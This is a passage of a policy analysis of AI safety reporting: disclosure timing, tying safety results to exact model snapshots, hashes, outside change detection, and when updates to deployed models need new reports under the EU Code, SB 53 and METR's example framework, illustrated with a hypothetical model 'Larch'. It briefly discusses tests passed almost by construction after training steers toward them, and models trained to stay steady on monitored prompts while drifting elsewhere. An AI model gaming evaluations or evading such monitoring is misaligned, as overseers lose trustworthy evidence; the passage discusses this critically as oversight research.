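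The exemption for a forthcoming model lets a company skip reassessing a model it is about to surpass. A company that released a more capable model every few weeks could use the exemption repeatedly to avoid reassessing its older models. The AI Office would still get a report on each new model, subject to the Code's other exceptions, but customers often keep using an older model after its successor is released.

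Anthropic has voluntarily committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that these reports go further than system cards by assessing overall risk and giving the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy models. The reports cover Anthropic's public models and internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

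Each report describes Anthropic's models and conduct as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Since the next report may come six months later, a model that enters use just after that date could go unreported for about seven months. The August 2026 report covered models as of 15 July, so a model that staff began using on 16 July might not appear until February 2027.

Anthropic's policy has two additional triggers that can shorten the wait. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed. It also does so within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than those it has analysed. The 30 days run from that determination rather than from the model's first use, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. If Larch's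 developer had the same policy and reached its view when testing ended on 20 March, the analysis would be due on 19 April, almost fourteen weeks after engineers started using Larch.

The next risk report must also revisit decisions made between reports to use such models internally, and discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable. This gives readers an account of the decisions, but too late to influence them.

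Outside review takes longer still. Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside review if the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions. On 10 November 2026 the company said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so its next risk report may well need outside review.

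The policy asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. METR published its review of part of the February report on 8 May. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which disputes part of the August report, appeared on 5 November. Each review came more than two months after the report it examined. If Anthropic published every three months, reviews that took this long would arrive shortly before the next report, leaving little time to act on them.

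Anthropic would not necessarily break the law by missing a risk report. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic says it addresses that law's requirements in separate compliance documents.

### Disclosure before and during training

Some proposals would begin disclosure before a model exists. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies committed to assess risks across a model's life, including before and during training as appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests what they could disclose before a large training run:

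- when training should start and finish, and how much computing it will use;
- what the training data contain, including any biological sequences;
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it may approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for surprises during training;
- where the computers are, who owns them and how the company will protect them; and
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

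Early information helps testers and governments plan ahead and check a company's claims. If a company expects modest abilities from a training run that uses unusually large amounts of computing power and data, officials can ask why. If Larch's developer had promised in November to give outside experts six weeks with the final model, readers of the May report would have seen that the experts instead got three weeks with an earlier snapshot.

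Belfield argues that companies already hold this information and that documenting it would cost little compared with training, so paperwork is a weak objection. Commercial secrecy is a stronger one, because training dates and computing budgets can reveal a company's costs and likely release date to competitors, and security details could help an attacker. Belfield proposes publishing limited information and sharing the rest only with trusted bodies such as the company's home government. Forecasts made before training can also be wrong, so they are better as a warning than as a substitute for testing the finished model.

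Governments could start with a simpler notification. In its 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan, METR recommended preparing for a possible requirement to report training runs and deployments above a certain scale. The EU Code already requires signatories to run lighter evaluations during development, at points they can define by time, amount of training compute or who has access to the model. The results help a company decide whether it needs a deeper assessment, but the first Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market.

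In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed incidents involving models still under test, although California's law did not require them to. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would reveal some failures sooner, but it would not require a report on a powerful internal model that had caused no incident.

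### A short report first and a full one later

A combined rule would require a short report at release and a fuller one on a fixed calendar. The short report could resemble the EU's interim Model Report and give the company's reasons for release. The calendar report would add detailed test results and outside experts' findings, and would cover the most capable internal models.

Customers would then have the company's reasoning on the first day, while testers would have more time for work that takes weeks. Outsiders would also learn about unreleased models. For a company with many similar models, one full report might take less work than a long system card for each.

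The drawback is that customers would start to depend on a model before they could examine most of the evidence. On a 13-week cycle, they would wait an average of 6.5 weeks for the full report. A company could also put reassuring results in the short report and save the worrying ones for later. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the short report to include every result that influenced the release decision. Companies would again face some pressure to rush, because they would need those results by launch day, but a company should not release a model before finishing the tests it relies on.

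Under this rule, Larch's short report would appear with the preview on 7 April and its full report on 30 June. By then the company would have replaced Larch-c with Larch-d. If the experts had spent May testing Larch-c, customers would receive a thorough report on a snapshot they had stopped using three weeks earlier.

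## Linking a report to an exact model version

Larch's customers would notice that mismatch only if the company had named Larch-c in the report and told them that "Larch" now meant Larch-d. Developers often leave out at least one of these details.

### Names that move and names that stay fixed

OpenAI uses the name "GPT-5" for several models of different sizes and speeds, so a test result for "GPT-5" could belong to any of them. *GPT-5*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, lists a snapshot with its own name, gpt-5-2025-08-07, and explains that customers can use snapshots to lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. The page also lists a shorter name, gpt-5, which is an alias. As with "Larch", the company can put a new snapshot behind that alias without customers changing their software.

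Aliases suit customers who want each improvement as it arrives. Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *The next generation of Claude Models* recommended aliases for experiments and fixed names for finished products. Anthropic typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of releasing it.

Customers can no longer tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names between those two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated gpt-6-astra under snapshots and aliases. OpenAI calls it the "default snapshot", which suggests it is fixed, but customers have no date to compare with the one on a safety report.

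### From a report to an answer

A customer can apply a test result to the model she is using only if the developer names the tested snapshot in the report and the service tells her which snapshot answered her request. Someone outside the company must also be able to confirm that the two match. With the names alone, she can catch a mix-up, such as reading a report on Larch-c while using Larch-d, but she still has to trust the company to label its answers correctly.

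Regulators have the same problem. Chauvin and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that regulators assess a model at the start and then assume the company keeps serving the same one through its API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send requests.

In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall looked for these links at nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their 29 questions covered how each company names versions, records changes, retires models and connects safety tests to versions, and whether outsiders can repeat or monitor its results. They used four more questions to assess the public documentation of seven services that host other companies' models, such as Amazon's AWS Bedrock.

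| What an outsider could find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety report that names the tested snapshot | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they rarely link those results to a model version that a customer can request. Matching results to a version is even harder for people who use AI through an app, because none of the seven developers with a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot ran on.

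The developers scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere could score at most 35, because it has no comparable chatbot to assess, and its 22 points were a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's. The totals also include points for practices such as giving long notice before retiring a model, so the individual rows better show whether a reader can link a report to a model.

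One person did all the scoring, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have disagreed. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples. The scores reflect only what companies disclose, so a company with perfect internal records would still score zero if it did not publish them.

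The zero in the last row depends on a strict standard. The paper's written definition requires only that an outsider be able to trace an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. Anthropic comes close to meeting this definition, because the name claude-opus-4-7 refers to one fixed snapshot and the company stated in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall still gave it no credit, because Anthropic itself supplies the name in each response and outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's customers can therefore guard against honest mistakes but not against a false label, while customers of most of the other companies can't guard against either.

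### Two names that lead nowhere exact

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists safety scores for several variants under names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Neither is the name of a snapshot. Customers can request the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 through the API, but OpenAI did not state in the card which scores, if any, came from it. Because the snapshot is dated the day GPT-5 launched, a reader might guess that it is close to one of the tested models, but could not confirm this. The reader also could not find out which edition of OpenAI's usage policy applied during the tests, because the policy covers the whole service and is not tied to a model version.

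Customers had no dated name for gpt-5-main. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a researcher asked the company for a dated snapshot of the model so that its behaviour would not change after researchers published results.

DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and over nineteen months the company pointed it to ten documented releases in turn. A researcher who reported testing "deepseek-chat" without giving a date could have tested any of them. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so a reader who has the date can work out which one the researcher tested. But she would have no safety scores from DeepSeek to match with that release, because the company scored zero on all seven questions about connecting safety evaluations to versions, including the one about publishing numerical safety results.

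### The same weights in a different product

Larch's answers depend on more than its weights, filter and tools. Companies usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message. Their filters are often safety classifiers, which are separate models that look for dangerous content. A router may send a request to a different model. The company may also run the weights at lower numerical precision, rounding each number to save memory, which can change some answers.

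Any of these can make one model behave differently in two places. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A business that uses the API with its own system prompt may not get that improvement. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, people using the app get an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and a notice about the switch. The API blocks the request by default.

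Abraham and Bucknall found further differences between hosts:

- Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filters content by default, with a filter that OpenAI's own API does not have.
- Together AI discloses that it runs the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.
- Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Bedrock's customers still needed an accurate safety report for a model that its developer had stopped serving.

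The software around a model can also change. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights behind a model's name, but warns that routers, classifiers and the procedure for choosing each word can change. It tells customers that if a stable model starts behaving differently, the most likely reason is an infrastructure update. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a fault in how they processed images. It kept both names and advised customers to rerun any evaluations that involved images. OpenAI disclosed the date and the models affected, but customers who had tested the models on images in those three days had results for a system that no longer existed.

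Developers also test models without the safeguards that customers will encounter. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests this way to see how the model behaved on its own, but kept the protections for under-18s on when it tested them. Both choices are sensible, but readers need to know which safeguards were active as well as which snapshot the company tested.

### Results from an earlier checkpoint

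Like Larch's testers, outside experts often test an earlier checkpoint, a snapshot saved during training. miclchen collected several examples in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch.

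OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.5 system card that SecureBio had used earlier checkpoints. Readers therefore know not to treat the findings as results for the released model, but they also need to know what changed afterwards. Anthropic used a clearer rule in its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All results came from the final snapshots unless the company specified otherwise, and it noted throughout whether the tested version had the extra safeguards.

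Testing an earlier checkpoint can make a released model look safer than it is. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 is an old but clear example. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz criticised the company for testing dangerous capabilities on a checkpoint substantially worse than the released model. An OpenAI employee had explained online that the checkpoint was worse at following instructions, and that the tests were meant to certify that the model was not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. That defence is weak because a model that struggles to follow instructions will fail tasks that a better version could complete. A low score from the checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the released model is safe.

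*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* made a similar complaint in March 2026. It said that OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out the same day and was probably stronger at biological research and cyberattack. A reader who used the Thinking card to judge Pro might have underestimated Pro's capabilities.

Some developers report the highest score from several checkpoints. Anthropic did this for some dangerous capabilities in the Opus 4.7 card, and included versions with their safeguards removed. This is cautious, because a skill that appears in any checkpoint may be recoverable in the released one. But the highest score may not belong to any model that customers can use, and chance inflates it. If five checkpoints would each score 50% on average, on a test where chance typically moves a score by four percentage points,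 the highest of their five scores will average almost 55%. A reader who compares that with a single score of 50% for last year's model could mistake the difference for progress.

Even when a report identifies exactly which model passed its tests, readers may learn little from the pass if the company used the same tests during training. nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that Anthropic's process for Claude 4 seemed to involve running its alignment tests on many snapshots, using the results to steer training, and stopping once enough of the tests passed. The released snapshot would then pass almost by construction. Readers would learn more if the company also kept back some tests that had not influenced training.

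### Exact names and a public alias table

The easiest remedy is for developers to print the exact snapshot name beside each group of results. If a result came from an internal checkpoint, they could label the checkpoint and explain how it differs from the released snapshot. For Larch, the company would mark the experts' findings "Larch-b" and describe what it changed in the last two weeks of training. The extra work is small because the testers must already know which model they tested.

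*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) recommends publishing safety documentation in a machine-readable format with fields for the model's name and version. A buyer's software could then compare the version in the report with the one in use. Those fields would need to be compulsory to be of much use. The paper's scoring system gives the model's version only 2% of the total. It scores xAI at around 80% for the completeness of its documentation, while Abraham and Bucknall, who looked specifically at versions and changes, score the company at about 40%.

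A snapshot's name is less useful once the snapshot has been retired. *Clarification needed*, another forum post, quotes OpenAI's notice that it will shut down API access to gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 10 December 2026. After that, outsiders will not be able to run new tests on it through the API. The customer who wrote the post also could not tell whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after the snapshot behind it was retired. Even while a model is available, its name may not be enough to reproduce a result. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline scores depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic did not offer through its public API.

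A public alias table would help customers who don't pin a snapshot, and it should include dates and past entries. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer knew that gpt-4o pointed to a snapshot from August 2024 and wanted to know when that began. The thread includes a home-made table of aliases, but it lists only current targets, so it doesn't answer the question. Larch's table would need only two lines, one for Larch-c from 7 April and one for Larch-d from 9 June. A customer investigating a bad answer from May could then look up which model gave it.

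### Content hashes

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Replicate, one of the seven hosts in *Silent Updates*, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash of the version she tested and later request exactly that version. Replicate's system shows that this is practical, but no other company in the sample offered anything equivalent.

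Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the safety report. With a closed model, customers can see the hash but not the file, so they must trust that the company computed the hash honestly and is running that file. An auditor with access to the company's servers could check both.

A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the system, such as its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they would have the same hash. But Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing software exploits, while Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 because its classifiers routed such requests to that model. The hash also would not have changed when Anthropic altered one of Fable 5's safeguards in June.

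Some findings depend mainly on the weights. In *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from training, and a shared hash would support it. Making the same inference about what a user can get the product to do would be a mistake.

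A company could extend the method by hashing its system prompt, classifiers and routing rules. It could publish the hashes without revealing the files, so secrecy is not much of an obstacle. But a hash changes as much for a corrected typo as for a removed safeguard. Customers would see frequent new hashes and still depend on the company to explain which changes mattered.

### Detecting changes from outside

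Outsiders can also look for changes in a model's answers. Some services return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. These vary slightly between requests even when the model hasn't changed, but Chauvin and colleagues used simple statistics to separate real changes from this noise. They could detect a single step of further training.

A second method works when customers see only the words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), also by Chauvin and colleagues, searches for prompts on which the model gives two possible next words almost exactly the same raw score. It then relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each choice. If one word's score is higher by d and the temperature is T, the model picks that word with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), so a tie gives 50%. If an update raises one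 score by 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 rises to 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 100,000 answers to be confident of the difference. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises above 99.99%, so a handful of answers is enough. On a benchmark of small changes, the method performed about as well as those that use log probabilities, and it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only words.

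Customers of the newest models may not be able to use either method. OpenAI does not provide log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, and customers cannot set its temperature or turn off its reasoning before it answers. The company may have good product reasons for these restrictions, but the restrictions make outside monitoring harder as the models become more dangerous.

A monitor also needs a baseline from the tested snapshot. If a company swapped that snapshot for another before launch, an outsider who began watching on launch day would record the substitute as the baseline and miss the swap. Developers could publish reference answers from the tested snapshot with the report, though a dishonest service might recognise those prompts and treat them differently. Resellers could also swap models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for "relays", services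 that pass customers' requests on to a model.

Contracts can also get in the way. *Silent Updates* reports that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere prohibits it explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against building competing products, which they might apply to benchmarking. These clauses are probably less of a risk for an academic who sells nothing than for a rival company. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, which could be limited to non-commercial researchers who publish their methods and notify the company.

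Even with legal protection and a good baseline, a monitor learns only that a model's answers have shifted. Someone watching Larch on 10 June could tell that it had changed overnight, but she would have to ask the company whether the cause was new weights, a new filter or a server repair, and whether the change affected anything in the safety report.

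## Changes to a released model that require an update

The company may not know right away whether a change affects its report. It can respond to a change by writing a new report, publishing an addendum (a dated supplement that leaves the original text in place) or adding a line to a log. Testers could not keep up if every reworded system prompt needed a new report. But a line in a log is not enough when a model has become much better at breaking into computer networks.

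### California's undefined phrase

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model but does not define that phrase. Instead, a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. Inside Global Tech's legal summary, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), also leaves the definition to the framework.

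Each large developer therefore writes its own test and is legally bound to follow it. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports, but they don't need a framework, so they may have no written test.

One company might count only new weights as a modification, while another might also count any powerful new tool. The statute partly supports both readings. It includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in a model's computing total, which suggests that a modification is a kind of training. But it also defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", and a system can include tools and filters.

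A vague test carries less legal risk for a company than a precise one, as with its other promises. So the level of detail in a company's framework, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues highlight, also determines how much room it has to avoid a new report. New York and Illinois may have the same problem. California's yearly review of definitions won't necessarily fix it, because the review must cover who counts as a frontier developer and which models count as frontier models, but doesn't have to cover what "substantially modified" means.

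### Grounds for an update in the EU Code

Under the EU Code, the need for an update depends on the argument in the existing report. Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. The chapter gives five examples:

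- A condition that the company listed in the report as one that would overturn its justification has come true.
- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or access to resources have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different systems.
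- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- The original tests have lost their validity, or new developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

The listed conditions may be the most useful, because people can check whether one has been met instead of arguing about whether a change is "material". Suppose Larch had stated in its May report that its conclusion on biological weapons would no longer hold if it loosened the filter or let the model browse the web. It would then have had to update the report for the July filter change and again for the September tools. But the company chooses the conditions, and one that wants discretion over when to update will keep them general.

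New uses and incidents can require an update even when the company has not changed the model. A power company might start using Larch to control equipment, or a competitor's model with similar abilities might cause an accident that Larch could also cause.

The chapter also requires a safety margin that allows for changes such as improvements in capability after the assessment. If a small gain stays within the margin, the original justification still holds. The same gain may therefore require an update for a model close to the limit of acceptable risk, but not for one far below it. This is sensible, but an outsider who doesn't know the size of the margin can't tell whether the company should have updated its report.

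The five examples don't include weakened safeguards, although the chapter lists them among the reasons to reassess a framework. The general test still covers them. If the company relied on Larch's biology filter to justify the release, loosening the filter undermines that justification even though the model is no more capable than before.

### Deliberate changes and discoveries

The Code sets different deadlines for changes a company makes and problems it discovers. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. If the company discovers a problem that requires an update, it should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time".

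The distinction makes sense because a company can delay its own change until testing is done, but it can't delay a weakness that customers' copies already have. Updating the report is also less urgent than dealing with the risk. If a discovery shows that the risks are no longer acceptable, the Code requires the company to act on the model itself, if necessary by restricting access to it or withdrawing it.

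For Larch, the company would have to finish its update before it added the September tools. The Code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and testing methods, so testing would have to begin by about 4 August, unless the company could reuse earlier results. The regulator might still see the update only after customers got the tools, because the company has five business days to submit a confirmed update.

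Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the company trained Larch-d to write better software, released it in June and learned in October that the training had also made the model better at writing exploits. If the company had good reason to expect this in June, the update was due before release; otherwise, the October finding is a discovery. A company that tests less before making a change can more easily claim later that the result surprised it. The Code's lighter tests limit this, because they continue after release and the company must justify their timing.

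The deadline for deliberate changes also applies only to changes to the model. If the company signed a contract to put an unchanged Larch in charge of a power grid, then on a literal reading it could finish its update within a reasonable time after the contract began.

### Versions that are "similarly safe or safer"

Many new versions are cheaper or slightly altered forms of a model that the company has already assessed. The Code allows lighter treatment if a version is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, and the version must meet three conditions:

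- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The version scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill in question. The company can ignore a negligible margin of error, and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

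A version that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, and the company doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to monitor it after release. If it qualifies for every risk, it is also exempt from the six-month renewal. The company must still justify the comparison in a Model Report.

If the company could use each new model as the reference model for the next, comparing Larch-d with Larch-c and then Larch-e with Larch-d, each version could be slightly more dangerous than the last without ever getting a full assessment. The Code appears to prevent this by requiring that the reference model has itself gone through the full process. It exempts models that were on the market before the Code came out, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

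A reference model can also lose its status, for example because somebody finds a serious flaw in it. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a version to go without its main evidence of safety.

### One training run, one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mostly settle whether a version is a new model or an old one, which a company might otherwise dispute to escape these rules. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds general abilities. Everything the company later develops from that run is part of the same model. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) sums this up by calling the original developer's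 later versions "never a new model".

All four Larch snapshots therefore count as the same model, as does any "Larch 2" that the company trains from the same base, so the company can't abandon its old documentation by choosing a new name. But EU law defines placing a model on the market as making it available there for the first time, so the duty to produce a Model Report before market placement seems to apply only once per training run. After that, a much better version needs an updated report only if it meets one of the tests in Measure 7.6. This makes the deadline for deliberate changes very important.

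The Commission applies a different rule to outside companies, which take on a developer's duties for a model they modify only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is one-third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission reasons that so much extra training will probably change the model significantly, in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. The threshold is a fraction because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computing.

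Suppose Larch's developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train it. A customer who trained it further would cross the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If the customer could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, a fallback threshold would apply. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is one-third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This is one-thirtieth of the threshold that would apply if the customer knew the original figure, so a customer can take on duties because the developer kept that figure secret.

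The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that lawyers had seen organisations materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original computing. The threshold also doesn't count changes to prompts and tools. An outside company that gave Larch a web browser, a new system prompt and access to a laboratory's equipment would use no training computing. It could still argue under the general test that it had changed the model's risk, but few companies will volunteer for extra duties.

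In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose using changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Testers could compare the two versions' abilities, or compare their answers question by question. They could also use signs that are easier to measure, such as the amount of extra training or data, once experiments had shown that these signs predict changes in behaviour. The study sets no thresholds because the researchers regard that as a legal and policy choice, and they see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

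They also consider borrowing from the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, under which a change that the company foresaw and assessed at the start does not count as a "substantial modification". They doubt that this would work for further training, because nobody can reliably predict how far it will shift a model's behaviour. It could work better for adding tools. Larch's company could test the model with a browser in March and add the browser in September, provided that neither had changed much in between.

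The European Commission's guidelines aren't binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. Companies and officials may therefore settle many disputes about material changes in private.

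### Fixed trigger points

A company that waits until it believes a change is material may never run the test that would show it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), in its November edition, deals with this by listing events that automatically lead to a light round of testing during development:

- each doubling of effective compute, which is training computing adjusted for more efficient methods;
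- the end of each phase of post-training, the further training that follows pre-training;
- giving more teams access to the model;
- giving the model new tools or other abilities;
- using the model to run significant internal operations; and
- signs of new capabilities on benchmarks.

Light tests can be automated. Each time the company tests the model, it works out which risk tier the model has reached and adjusts its safeguards. It fully assesses the model before release and whenever there is a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or access to resources, or in the assumptions behind the company's risk decision.

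Most of these events are easy to recognise. A company knows when it has finished a phase of training or connected the model to a browser, so it is harder to argue that no test was due. The events also catch different changes. A company that tested only when compute doubled could miss the effect of a new tool, which can matter even without further training. After release, a company could use much the same list, replacing "more teams" with "more customers".

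METR wrote the document as an example of how a company might comply with the EU Code and SB 53. METR does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels, and does not recommend it apart from those legal requirements. It also left a blank for the company to justify its choice of trigger points. That justification matters because doubling is a convenient threshold, and a dangerous ability could appear after a smaller increase.

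### Three triggers with different duties

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall argue that laws and codes rarely attach a measurable threshold to words such as "material" and "substantial". They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous ability that was absent before | Evaluate the model again in full |
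| Drift | A large enough shift in the model's answers to many fixed prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part of the surrounding system, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing, the tools or the computing allowed for each answer | Record the change in a log within a set time |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the company only has to know that it changed something and does not have to measure the effect first. It also covers changes that a computing threshold misses. The EU Code already mentions new tools and extra computing for each answer, but only when they make a material difference. The component trigger would require the company to log them whether or not they do.

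The proposal's list of components leaves out new weights and lower numerical precision because they change the model itself, though both would be simple to add. As the list stands, a company might have to log a reworded system prompt but not a new snapshot whose answers had drifted only a little. The capability trigger also counts any significant change in refusals, whether the model has become more or less cautious. A company that wanted to block a larger share of dangerous requests could therefore face a full evaluation, which might delay a useful fix. Under Measure 7.6, a stricter filter would not normally require an update because it would not undermine the case for release.

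Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and accept that somebody has to make value judgements about which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. They also acknowledge that companies could train their models to stay steady on the chosen prompts while changing elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder but not impossible. They also say the proposal suits models that a company runs on its own servers better than models people can download and alter.

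### A browser, more thinking time and a looser filter

Suppose Larch's company had made no changes to the model all summer, and then on 1 September gave Larch-c a web browser, let it use ten times as much computing power before answering, and loosened the classifier that blocks biology questions. The weights would be the same as in May.

| Rule | What the company owes |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | A new transparency report by 1 September if the changes meet the company's own test for a substantial modification; otherwise none |
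| EU Code | A full assessment and a finished update before 1 September if the changes materially undermine the case for release |
| EU computing threshold, if an outside company made the changes | Nothing, because the changes involve no training |
| METR's example framework, with its trigger points extended to released models | A light test before adding the browser, and a full assessment if the changes are material |
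| *Silent Updates* | Three log entries, plus updated documentation or a full evaluation if the measured changes are large enough |

Under the EU Code, the company would struggle to claim that the new version was similarly safe with respect to biological weapons risk. It knows that one safeguard is weaker, and the browser and extra thinking time could easily raise the benchmark scores. It might still be able to make the claim for a different risk, such as manipulation.

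How much new testing the company needs depends on how thoroughly its testers elicited the model's abilities in March. If they gave the model a browser and plenty of computing power, and tested it without the filter, their results may already describe its full ability in September. The company could then concentrate on whether the looser classifier still stops dangerous requests. If the testers limited the model to short answers and gave it no tools, the May results are a poor guide to the September product.

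The company should also test the changes together. Suppose that in May the filter let through 1% of dangerous requests and the model gave a useful answer to 20% of those, so about 0.2% of dangerous requests succeeded. If the looser filter lets through 2%, and the browser and extra thinking raise the share of useful answers to 30%, then 0.6% succeed. The risk has tripled, although each change alone might have looked modest.

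### Too many updates, or one too few

Fully assessing every change is impractical. If a company made 100 changes a year and one team spent 20 business days assessing each, the team would need about eight years to assess a year's changes. Some changes also don't affect a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the examples of moving a model to different hardware and performing the same calculations more efficiently.

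Frequent updates also take up readers' time. A customer who gets two notices a week about small changes will probably stop reading them, and may miss an important one. A strict rule might lead a company to delay useful fixes or save its changes for one large release.

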